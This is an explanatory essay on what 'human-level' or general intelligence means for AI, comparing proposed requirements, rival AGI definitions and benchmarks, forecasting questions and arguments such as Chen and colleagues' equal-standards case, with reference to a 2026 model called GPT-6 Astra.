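We can check a proposed requirement for human-level intelligence against people. If someone doesn't meet it but still has human-level intelligence, it isn't a requirement. The person has to be a sensible choice. A newborn is human, but nobody means a newborn's abilities when they talk about human-level intelligence.

Some requirements follow from what a word means, such as that you can't remember a lecture that hasn't happened yet. Others are facts about the world, such as that people need oxygen to live. Even a good imaginary example can refute only a claim about the first kind. A critic who says that intelligence needs a body may mean that a machine without one will never in fact learn certain things, and imagining a brain in a vat doesn't refute that. But the critic then needs evidence about machines as well as people, since birds need feathers to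 fly and aeroplanes don't.

**Lasting learning.** In the Daily Nous discussion, David Duffy compared language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that can leave people unable to retain new experiences and prone to filling the gaps with false memories. He did not think such deficits stop a person from being generally intelligent. The patients' decades of normal learning before they fell ill don't clearly set them apart from language models, which also learned a great deal before their training ended. A better reply to Duffy is that the patients have lost part of the range of things people can do. Someone with severe amnesia may reason well about a question in front of them yet be unable to learn a new job or follow a project for several weeks, as most adults can. So a mind can be intelligent without lasting learning, but it may not be able to do roughly what people can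 do. A patient with a good notebook might recover some of that range, and so might a model whose harness stores notes. This suggests requiring the range of abilities itself, whatever kind of memory makes it possible.

**Transfer to new domains.** It is much harder to find a person who counts as intelligent but can't apply what they know to new kinds of problem. Someone who could do only what they had rehearsed would be seriously disabled. Will Conner, another Daily Nous commenter, finds it plausible that anything generally intelligent must be able to transfer knowledge across domains. The requirement follows almost directly from breadth, since nobody can practise every task in advance. In the same discussion, Tim Maudlin imagines a look-up table so large that it contains a suitable reply to anything anyone could type. It would give good answers without carrying anything over from one case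 to another, and he thinks nobody would call it intelligent.

Transfer comes in degrees, and people are uneven at it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that humans acquire language easily but find logical reasoning about abstract propositions hard. Requiring some transfer is enough to exclude Deep Blue. To exclude a much more flexible system, a critic would have to say how much transfer is needed, and people would disagree about the amount.

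In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) argues that, beyond transfer, a system on the way to general intelligence must be able to change its own structure to suit a problem. He objects that a language model doesn't turn into a decision tree (a chart of successive choices) when one would work better. People don't change their own structure in this way either, but draw a decision tree on paper when they need one.

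**Forming goals.** Conner also finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively, which he says would rule out language models even in principle. Chen and his co-authors offer the Oracle of Delphi as a counterexample, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked. Conner says he would press a student who wrote this for much more argument. Chen and his co-authors also distinguish autonomy from what intelligence consists of, but Conner says this misses the point, because something can be necessary for intelligence without being part of it.

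Chen and his co-authors deny that intelligence requires autonomy, and they could have supported this with a human example. Neurologists have described patients who, after damage to structures deep in the brain, do almost nothing of their own accord but answer questions and solve problems well when prompted. Their intelligence seems largely intact. However, these patients can still work out the steps towards a goal that someone gives them, and intelligence may require that ability. A manager who asks an employee to find out why sales have fallen expects the employee to set dozens of smaller goals along the way. A system that couldn't do this would fail at a lot of ordinary work, but it might be able to do all such work without ever choosing its own ultimate aims. The position Chen and his co-authors take is compatible with this more modest requirement, since they say that coding agents can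 draft features and fix bugs automatically once a user has started them.

Chen and his co-authors argue that a system doesn't need a body to be intelligent. In their article, they say people would credit a disembodied alien on the radio with intelligence, and they call the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, reports that they also cite Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, as evidence that intelligence doesn't depend on the ability to move.

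Conner thinks Chen and his co-authors argue against a weak version of the claim that intelligence needs a body. As he understands it, people who make this claim mean that an intelligent system must receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it, not that it must have a human body. Hawking did that all his life, so he is not much like a brain in a vat. Conner also accuses Chen and his co-authors of switching between "intelligence" and "general intelligence", since the alien might have the first without the second.

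The article begins by characterising AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. In the Daily Nous discussion, Daniel Story says it is strange to then accuse critics of anthropocentrism. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, the alien on the radio may be intelligent but lacks one of the abilities in the article's own description.

Story is right that a human-level standard is a human standard, but he hasn't shown that it requires a body, because "almost all" allows some gaps and it isn't obvious that moving one's limbs is a cognitive task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think grasping something with five fingers takes intelligence. Hawking could not do that for decades, and nobody put him below the human level because of it. He is weaker evidence on whether a mind could develop without a body, since he moved normally until he was about 20. Melanie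 Mitchell, a computer scientist whose talk appears in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), calls it a fallacy to think that intelligence happens only inside the brain. That supports Conner's version of the requirement better than it supports requiring a body, and a program that runs code, reads the error messages and tries again already gets feedback of a kind.

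**Learning from few examples.** Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to take in the whole internet first. Chen and his co-authors reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is just as good as one who got there in a year. This is convincing for people, since we don't discount an ability because someone was slow to learn it. Elisa Freschi answers in the Daily Nous discussion that the gap between an infant and a language model is far too large for the comparison to hold. She thinks the simplest explanation is that the baby recognises a pattern while the model relies on the quantity of data. Duffy doubts that a difference in quantity makes the two processes incomparable, and Joshua Harris replies that it is at least strong evidence that they are.

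Freschi may be right about how the models learn, but that wouldn't show that there is something they can't do. The chess comparison is about ability after learning. A very different learning process is a reason to suspect that a system's skills won't carry over to unfamiliar tasks, and researchers can test that directly. Efficiency matters more if a human-level system has to keep learning after its training, because a worker who needed a million examples of every new task would be useless in most jobs.

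### Lacking several features at once

Each of these human examples counts against only one requirement. Patients with amnesia have bodies and learned to speak as children from comparatively little data. Hawking had a good memory and many goals. Nobody lacks all the disputed features at once, so the examples don't show that a machine could lack all of them and still be human-level.

In the seven-of-ten example, a system with no lasting learning, no goals of its own, no body and a poor ability to learn from few examples would have at most six of the ten features. It would be ruled out, even though none of the four absences would rule it out alone. The complaints of Quattrociocchi and colleagues about current systems are more persuasive taken together in this way than as separate disqualifications.

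But a cumulative case depends on how one divides up the features. Someone could reasonably count lasting learning and learning from few examples as one ability. If an ability the system has then fills the empty place on the list, the same system lacks only three of the ten features, and it qualifies.

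## What the rival definitions say of present systems

Anyone designing a test for AGI must decide which human abilities to include, how finely to divide them and how well a machine must do at each. Researchers and companies have made these choices very differently. On 10 September 2026, a week after GPT-6 Astra came out, the AGI Society compared the model with more than a dozen proposals, some decades old, and noted that researchers had not settled on any of them.

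In the comparison, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models, not Astra, for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, a test of originality. It also said that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other abilities that researchers had proposed as signs of general intelligence. The lack of results for Astra in these areas does not count as failure.

### Conversation, invention and coffee

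In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then says which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. He didn't say that a machine that did this well would be intelligent. People who use the game as a test today usually set a higher bar, and pass a machine only if interrogators do no better than chance.

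Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the five-minute version with two separate groups of participants. Each participant talked to another person and one of four systems at the same time, then judged which was the human. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to adopt a humanlike persona, over the actual human 73% of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, which was statistically no different from guessing. They picked GPT-4o only 21% of the time, slightly less than the 23% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

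A machine passed the Turing test by the usual standard in March 2025. But ELIZA fooled nearly a quarter of its interrogators, which suggests that a five-minute conversation is too short to reveal much. A two-hour conversation with a suspicious expert would be a much harder test.

The Lovelace Test, which Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues proposed in 2001, requires a machine to produce something that its designers cannot explain from its design. The test made more sense when programmers wrote a program's rules by hand. The engineers who train a large language model can rarely explain a particular output in detail, so a model might pass because nobody understands it well rather than because it is original.

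Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, suggested that a human-level machine should be able to walk into a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee. Most adults can find the kitchen, the coffee and a mug, and work out how to use an unfamiliar coffee maker. Astra can't do this alone because it has no body, and if it were connected to a robot that dropped the mug, it would be hard to tell whether the model or the robot's hand was at fault. Astra by itself therefore falls short if a human-level machine must be able to do housework, but the test hasn't been used to assess its mental abilities alone.

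### Doing people's jobs

In 2005 the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test. A human-level machine would be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs machines could do acceptably. OpenAI's 2018 charter also defines AGI by work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reads this as requiring a system to cover a wide range of work, do it better than people and operate with a high degree of autonomy. The system doesn't need consciousness or emotions.

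Other companies use similar words but set different standards. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) quotes Google's definition, AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and Microsoft's remark that people often see AGI as the point where AI matches human performance at all tasks. A machine that beats people at 40 tasks out of 100, equals them at 30 and loses at 30 would satisfy Google's wording, because it is at least as capable as people at 70. But it outperforms them at only 40, which is too few for OpenAI's "most", and it falls far short of matching them at all 100. The result would also depend on which 100 tasks were chosen and which people the machine was compared with.

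OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of operating a computer. According to 吴, the model did worse on tests closer to real office work, scoring 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks. 吴 concludes that Astra can match or exceed people when the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but often fails when a job is long and its goal is vague. The scores can't be converted directly into a share of jobs Astra could do, and a human professional might not get 100% either. But they give little support to the idea that Astra can outperform people at most work largely on its own, and much economically valuable work is physical.

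Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* reaches a firmer verdict on the models of early 2026. If AGI means an AI you would hire over a person for almost any job, he thinks it clearly doesn't exist yet. Some people reply that the intelligence is already there and just needs the right software around it. Todd answers that some of the gaps are in raw skill, and that AGI doesn't exist until someone builds that software. The second point is convincing if the question is about existing systems, but a forecaster would still want to know whether the missing part requires a few months of engineering or a scientific discovery.

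Fletcher and Khan also describe what Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls the Economic Turing Test. An agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer decides to hire it. When AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by how much money they involve, Mann would call it transformative AI, a term he prefers to AGI. An advantage of the test is that employers already know how to decide whom to hire, but an agent might struggle to hide that it is an AI in any job that involves meeting people.

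For several years OpenAI's definition also had legal consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recalls that when Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI said the money would help it build AGI. The companies' agreement denied Microsoft the benefit of any AGI that OpenAI built, so Microsoft had a reason to want AGI to come late. Leaked documents later showed that the companies had set the threshold for AGI at $100 billion in profits. A revised agreement of 28 October 2025 required independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Elon Musk had the opposite interest to Microsoft's, and claimed in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 and two of its successors had already achieved a form of AGI.

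Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. As Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Definition of AGI*, the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. A human-level machine could also lose money for years if it were expensive to run or had cheap competitors.

### Scores and levels

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter put forward the most mathematical of the definitions. They define an agent's universal intelligence as

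Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in a set E.

π is the agent, which could be a person, a program or an animal. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that give the agent a total reward of at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, so it measures how well the agent achieves goals there. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An environment that needs a 10-bit program gets a weight of 2^(−10), or about a thousandth, while one that needs a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. An agent therefore scores highly by doing well in many environments, with the simpler ones counting more.

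This definition doesn't refer to people, which Fletcher and Khan consider part of its attraction, but it therefore sets no human-level score. Setting one would require calculating a person's score, which nobody can do exactly because there is no general method for calculating K. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a related, more practical test that generates interactive environments automatically and can be used on agents of very different speeds and abilities. An approximate score would help to rank systems, but someone would still have to choose which people to compare them with. A person might also do badly in most of the simple abstract worlds that dominate the sum, because those worlds are nothing like ordinary life.

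Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues published in 2023, gives systems a rank instead of a score. It rates performance separately from generality. An Emerging AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A Competent AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults at most of these tasks, an Expert AGI the 90th and a Virtuoso AGI the 99th, while a Superhuman AGI outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and similar models in the Emerging class and reported that no public system had reached the Competent level. Aguilera Briones notes that the Competent level corresponds to what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

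The Competent level is harder to reach than it sounds because it compares a machine with "skilled adults". The machine's legal writing is judged against that of lawyers, and its programming against that of programmers. Hardly anyone is as good as the median practitioner of most skills, so a machine could do roughly what an ordinary adult can do and still be rated only Emerging. Morris and colleagues also left open exactly which tasks to test, so two people could place Astra at different levels by choosing different tasks.

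Hendrycks, Song and their 31 co-authors specify much more precisely what to test. To count as AGI, a system must match or exceed a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and in its proficiency at each. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by analysing a century of results from human intelligence tests. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

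| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising words to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating information | 2% | 4% |
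| Long-term memory storage | Continually learning new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without invention | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The scores vary widely between abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model's strengths can hide such weaknesses. A model with a very long context window (the text it can take into account at once) may appear to remember a whole project when it is only holding the text in working memory. They argue that this takes a lot of computing power and becomes unreliable when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. Looking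 facts up in a database can similarly hide a model's tendency to make things up.

Hendrycks and colleagues also accept that the total could mislead, since a system with complete amnesia could still score 90%. Combining the same ten scores differently changes the result a lot. A geometric mean gives GPT-5 0%, because it scored zero for storing new memories. Averaging the square roots of the scores and then squaring that average penalises unevenness less and gives 49%. They chose equal weights to reward breadth, and say that other weights would be reasonable. They recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

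GPT-5's total of 57% also doesn't mean that it was 57% as intelligent as a well-educated adult. In the paper, a full score represents someone who has mastered everything on the list. Many graduates would lose points in calculus or music, so a system scoring a little under 100% could be as able as most of the people it is supposed to match. Testing a sample of ordinary adults would show how far below 100% the human range extends.

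In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues set up for the definition still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd expected the later GPT-5.4 to beat 57%, and Astra would probably score higher still. But a model that scores zero on long-term memory storage can't total more than 90%. Astra does not learn in a lasting way, so it very likely isn't AGI by this definition, though nobody has published its score. Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, gives a 50% chance that some system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030 (note to Khoja and Hiscott, 2025, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*).

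### Forecasting questions and a bet

Forecasters need a definition that will eventually produce a plain yes or no. The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions about AGI, and each describes a single system that can pass four tests.

The easier question asks when someone will announce a "weakly general" system. It must:

- pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot competition
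- score at least 90% on a demanding set of Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve by common sense
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and after training on fewer than ten such exams
- learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

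The harder question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists the other three requirements. The system must be able to assemble a detailed model of a 1970s Ferrari, or something equivalent. It must average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering dozens of academic subjects, with at least 75% in every subject. It must also solve 90% of the programming problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt.

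The two questions set different human standards. The easier set of tasks should be easy for a typical college-educated person. The harder set need only be possible for at least some people, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold.

Neither question had been settled by late July 2026. The Metaculus forecasts were then September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one, compared with June 2028 and February 2033 a month earlier. The question about the general system, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, was still open in early December, with a forecast of 15 April 2030, so the forecasters had not accepted the claims made for Astra in September as an answer.

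The easier question may stay open for reasons that have little to do with models' ability. gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI* reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, thinks different models have already passed each of its parts. He credits GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the conversation. But the question requires a single system to pass them all. A company that trains on most of the public internet would also find it hard to prove that its model had seen fewer than ten SAT exams. And judges can expose many chatbots by asking for something their makers forbid, which doesn't measure how well the model thinks.

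Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on their ten tasks at the end of 2024 for a bet that runs until the end of 2027. Six are demanding but fairly ordinary:

- following a new film and explaining its plot and characters
- doing the same for a new novel
- writing short biographies without inventing anything
- learning almost any new video game within hours
- writing persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
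- writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language.

A seventh task is to translate any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. The other three are to write a Pulitzer-worthy book, write an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and make a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery. The AGI Society says that Marcus and Brundage treated success at eight of the ten as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

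Since only seven of the ten tasks fall below prize level, a machine that does eight must manage at least one prize-winning feat. Almost no human could pass. Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence, and that Marcus helped write the Hendrycks definition before turning to this much harder list. The complaint is fair if anyone uses the list as a requirement, but the list makes good sense as a sufficient condition, because a single machine that did eight such different things would be hard to dismiss as narrow. Astra's results with unfamiliar games and its work checking OpenAI's proposed proof about fluid flow are relevant to two of the tasks, but they don't establish success at either.

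### Whether the verdicts agree

The table gives the most recent verdict under each proposal. "Not tested" means the evidence above contains no direct attempt by Astra, and should not count as a failure.

| Definition or test | What it requires | Latest verdict | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Interrogators can't pick out the machine | Passed by GPT-4.5 in a five-minute version, March 2025 | Not tested |
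| Coffee test | Making coffee in a strange house | None for a language model alone | Not tested; has no body |
| Nilsson's employment test | Doing the jobs people ordinarily do | Not met, early 2026 | Does some of the work; falls short on office and professional benchmarks |
| Universal intelligence | High reward across all computable environments | None, because it sets no human threshold | Not tested |
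| *Levels of AGI* | Median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks | Emerging, one level too low, 2023 | Not tested against an agreed set of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% over ten abilities | GPT-5 at 57%, October 2025 | No published score; very likely below 100% |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most valuable work, with high autonomy | Not met, early 2026 | No good evidence that it qualifies |
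| Metaculus, weakly general | Four tests, one system | Open, July 2026 | Not tested on all four |
| Metaculus, general | Four harder tests, including a model car | Open, December 2026 | Not tested on all four |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | Undecided until the end of 2027 | Not tested on all ten |

The definitions lead to different verdicts. A machine has passed a short form of the imitation game, several of the other definitions exclude the systems that people have judged by them, and universal intelligence yields no answer. Some of the disagreement comes from dates, since a rating from 2023 can't settle anything about a model from 2026. But some would remain even if every test had been run on Astra on the same day, because a system can succeed in conversation, as GPT-4.5 did, without being able to assemble a model Ferrari.

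The negative verdicts also have different causes. The main obstacle is memory under the Hendrycks definition, the range of work required under OpenAI's, and may well be robotics under the harder Metaculus question. Someone who disputes one of these requirements still has to address the others.

### One threshold or many

The disagreement could mean that "human-level" doesn't name a single threshold. Fletcher and Khan point out that the comparison could be with the best person at each task, a randomly chosen person, an average, or everyone together. Choosing the tasks is also difficult if, as the philosopher P. D. Magnus thinks, intelligence is a tangle of abilities. In that case, people who ask how far along a machine is are wrongly treating those abilities as a single scale.

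Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that general intelligence, artificial or natural, does not exist. Different problems need different abilities, she says, and these can conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but the constant changes in their minds make them poor long-term planners. Such conflicts are a good reason not to expect one mind to be the best at everything. They are less of a problem for a definition that requires only human level, because adults are passable at both learning and planning.

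Psychologists have evidence that human mental ability is partly general. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well at one kind of mental test tend to do well at others. Statisticians can summarise this pattern with the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between people. This combination, called the general factor, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in human test scores.

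Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the method to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Among 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, partly because newer models are better at everything. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor still accounted for 77%, well above the figure for humans.

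Krakauer also found signs that the factor is weakening. On four of the benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released in the year to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began building models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer takes this as a hint that models are becoming more specialised, but admits that four models are too few to confirm it.

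Krakauer also found that after he subtracted the general factor, the leftover scores tended to correlate negatively, by −0.24 on average. This is weak evidence of trade-offs between abilities. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so subtracting it forces each model's leftover scores to add up to roughly zero. With five benchmarks, the average correlation then has to be about −1/4 whether or not there are trade-offs. The pairs of benchmarks whose leftover scores still rise and fall together, such as competition mathematics and advanced science, are more informative than the average.

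Even a very strong general factor wouldn't show where the human level is. Krakauer's scale runs from 0 for the weakest of the 19 models to 100 for the strongest, and it includes no people. The method also works only on differences between models, so if every model scores zero for storing new memories, that ability drops out of the calculation. The models' scores on five written tests can therefore rise and fall together even if every model lacks the same major ability.

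W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept, introduced in 1956, would explain why people keep arguing even when they have the same test results. Gallie had in mind words such as "art" and "democracy". People use such words to praise things that have several parts, and they can reasonably rank those parts differently. Each side knows that others use the word differently, and defends its own use. Aguilera Briones finds several of these features in "intelligence", but leaves open whether the sides also agree on a model case, as Gallie required, though human beings are the obvious candidate. A contested word can still have clear applications. Political theorists have argued about democracy for centuries, but no one seriously suggests that an absolute monarchy is a democracy.

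The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no level of capability will suddenly transform the economy or the world, because a technology's effects depend on how people adopt it, and adoption takes years. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear explosion, which was unmistakable and had consequences within weeks. According to 吴, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly expects AGI to blend smoothly into existing growth, so that nobody will be able to find the turning point even afterwards.

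If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments and companies shouldn't base their plans on the day somebody declares AGI. But the question of whether a machine is human-level may still have an answer. A child becomes an adult without any sudden change in the household, yet a 40-year-old is still different from a toddler.

Most of these arguments can be answered by pointing out that a blurred threshold still leaves clear cases. A pocket calculator is below human level whichever adults it is compared with. A machine could also be clearly above it. If a single system could do any job, scored 100% on the ten abilities, built the Ferrari and passed as human in a two-hour conversation with suspicious experts, few people would care that "human-level" had never been precisely defined.

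The reply is limited because it doesn't establish how wide the blurred region is. If all abilities improved together, machines would cross it quickly and the argument would soon end. But a machine with abilities as uneven as GPT-5's could stay in the region for years, far better than people at most things and still unable to remember the previous week's events. Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

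The probability that AGI already exists depends on the definition. It should be close to one if the test is the five-minute imitation game, and close to zero if it is the harder Metaculus question. Two forecasters who publish dates for "AGI" without defining it may be forecasting different events, in which case the average of their dates is not a forecast of either.

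## Inferring general intelligence from what systems do well

People judge a new colleague's intelligence by talking to her and seeing how she deals with problems, not by checking her against a definition. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that we should judge machines the same way, and that current language models have human-level intelligence by that standard.

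### The equal-standards argument

Their argument has three premises:

1. Human beings have general intelligence.
2. We recognise it in one another from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head.
3. Current language models do at least as well by these signs as many people whom we recognise as generally intelligent.

If we hold machines to the standard we use for people, the models therefore have general intelligence too.

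Alison Gopnik would reject the first premise, since she denies that general intelligence exists in anyone. In a passage that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran quotes on Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues call this view coherent but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. They also think Turing would have shared their assumption that general intelligence exists. Easwaran isn't convinced. Turing showed that a single machine can carry out any computation that any other such machine can, but that is a claim about computation, and his 1950 paper hardly uses the word "intelligence" after its title. The argument doesn't need Turing's support, and we can avoid Gopnik's objection by restating the argument as the claim that models have much the same broad collection of abilities as people, whether or not those abilities come from a single capacity.

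Chen and colleagues say general intelligence requires both breadth and depth, where depth means a high enough level in each domain. They don't propose a decisive test. Erika Johnson, reporting for their university, describes three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence. The first, the Turing-test level, is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

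They say that the best models of early 2026 had reached the first two tiers. They don't treat a machine's failure to reach the third as evidence against general intelligence, because hardly anyone reaches it. Most people never reach the second either, so we credit individuals with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for the models.

They argue largely by rejecting requirements that people don't meet. A generally intelligent system needn't be perfect, since experts make mistakes in their own fields, and people with false memories and biases still count as intelligent. It needn't master every subject, because nobody does. It needn't work like a human brain or surpass human beings, and it needs neither a body nor goals of its own. Speed, efficiency and profit may result from intelligence but don't define it. Johnson also gives their example of the octopus, which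 can control its eight arms independently. People can't do this, and nobody considers them less intelligent for it. These points remove bad reasons for denying that machines are intelligent, but the positive case depends on what the models can do.

Inferring intelligence from behaviour is an inference to the best explanation. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) traces the idea to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who used the word "abduction" for reasoning from an effect to a supposed cause. In 1965 Gilbert Harman popularised the closely related idea of inferring whichever hypothesis would best explain the evidence. If the lawn is wet in the morning, rain is a good explanation, but if the street is dry, a sprinkler is a better one.

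The strength of this inference depends on whether general intelligence explains a system's performance better than the alternatives do. A language model might answer a hard question well because it has a broad ability to solve problems, because it has stored the answer, or because it relies on shallow regularities that happen to work for questions like those in its training data. Chen and colleagues' argument succeeds only if broad ability explains the whole range of evidence better than the other two possibilities.

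### Language as a route to other abilities

Agüera y Arcas reaches a similar conclusion because he thinks mastering language brings much wider abilities. He suggested to Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task. The phrase adapts a term from computer science, where a method for solving a "complete" problem would also give a way to solve every other problem in its class. A chess program accepts only chess moves, but anyone can ask a language model to draft a contract, explain a joke or plan a bus journey, and Agüera y Arcas says the set of possible requests "becomes open-ended". Models can also use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

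A system can accept any request without being able to fulfil every one, though. ELIZA, the chatbot from the 1960s, also accepted any sentence. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes how it looked for keywords such as "father" and "everybody" and gave a stock reply to whichever ranked highest. If it found none and its other tricks failed, it might ask "Who is the psychiatrist here, you or me?" People could ask ELIZA to plan a bus journey, but it couldn't do it. Agüera y Arcas therefore needs evidence about the quality of the replies, which the expert tier supplies.

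Some of what people know may never be written down. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on his philosophy blog Leiter Reports, Brian Leiter says that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes rely on political preferences or views about social policy that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model trained on those opinions is not exposed to them.

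A commenter replied that this would make the model ignorant, not unintelligent. That is a fair defence of its intelligence, but a lawyer who wants to predict what a court will do still needs a model with the missing ability. Another commenter pointed out that models no longer learn only by imitating text. Companies also train them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and could probably train one to reason as Leiter thinks judges do. But then the ability would come partly from the extra training, so mastering language would not have been enough.

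### What knowing the source changes

Tim Maudlin accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but says on Daily Nous that the inference must take account of everything we know about how the behaviour came about. In a grocery store, a glance is usually enough to tell that an item grew on a plant, but not once you learn that many people have been making imitation fruit and that some of it may be on the shelves. Similarly, what a person's answer shows depends on whether it came from an ordinary brain or a phone. Maudlin regards this as proper reasoning from evidence, not as bias against machines.

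A simple calculation shows why he has a point. Suppose a student gets full marks in an exam. Let A be the hypothesis that she has mastered the subject, and let E be her result. Bayes's theorem says

P(A given E) / P(not A given E) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given not A)].

Suppose an examiner thinks a student is 50% likely to have mastered a subject, and students who have mastered it get full marks 90% of the time. If other students get full marks only 1% of the time, full marks raise the probability of mastery to about 99%. But if the exam paper leaked, and 60% of students without mastery would now get full marks, the same result raises the probability only to 60%. The examiner uses the same rule to update the probability in both cases. Treating people and machines equally means using that rule for both, but the same score can still support different conclusions.

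Some test scores may be weaker evidence of intelligence in models than in people. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls it circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it. Engineers optimise models to produce text that resembles human writing, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the models think as people do.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a related point about IQ tests. Language models can score above the human average, but those scores correlate with wider abilities only in humans, if at all. The same problem weakens the evidence from the expert tier. An olympiad medal is good evidence of a person's wider abilities because someone who wins one can almost certainly also learn a card game and remember what you told her yesterday. That link can fail in a model, as it does in GPT-5, which got full marks for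 mathematics and none for storing new memories. This objection bears more directly on human-level ability than the other objections to Chen and colleagues.

Testers who suspect that a model has already seen a test's questions can write new ones. If the model succeeds at many unfamiliar tasks of different kinds, stored answers and shallow regularities become worse explanations for its success. Testers can also check for ordinary abilities directly instead of inferring them from competition medals.

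Maudlin doesn't think better results could ever be enough. When another commenter asked whether a machine that worked very differently from us could count as intelligent because of its output alone, he said no. He would find intelligence much more plausible in a silicon-based alien, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. His objection is about whether ability is enough for intelligence, not about how strongly results support an ability. A machine that reliably did everything people can do would have human-level ability, even if Maudlin denied that it was intelligent.

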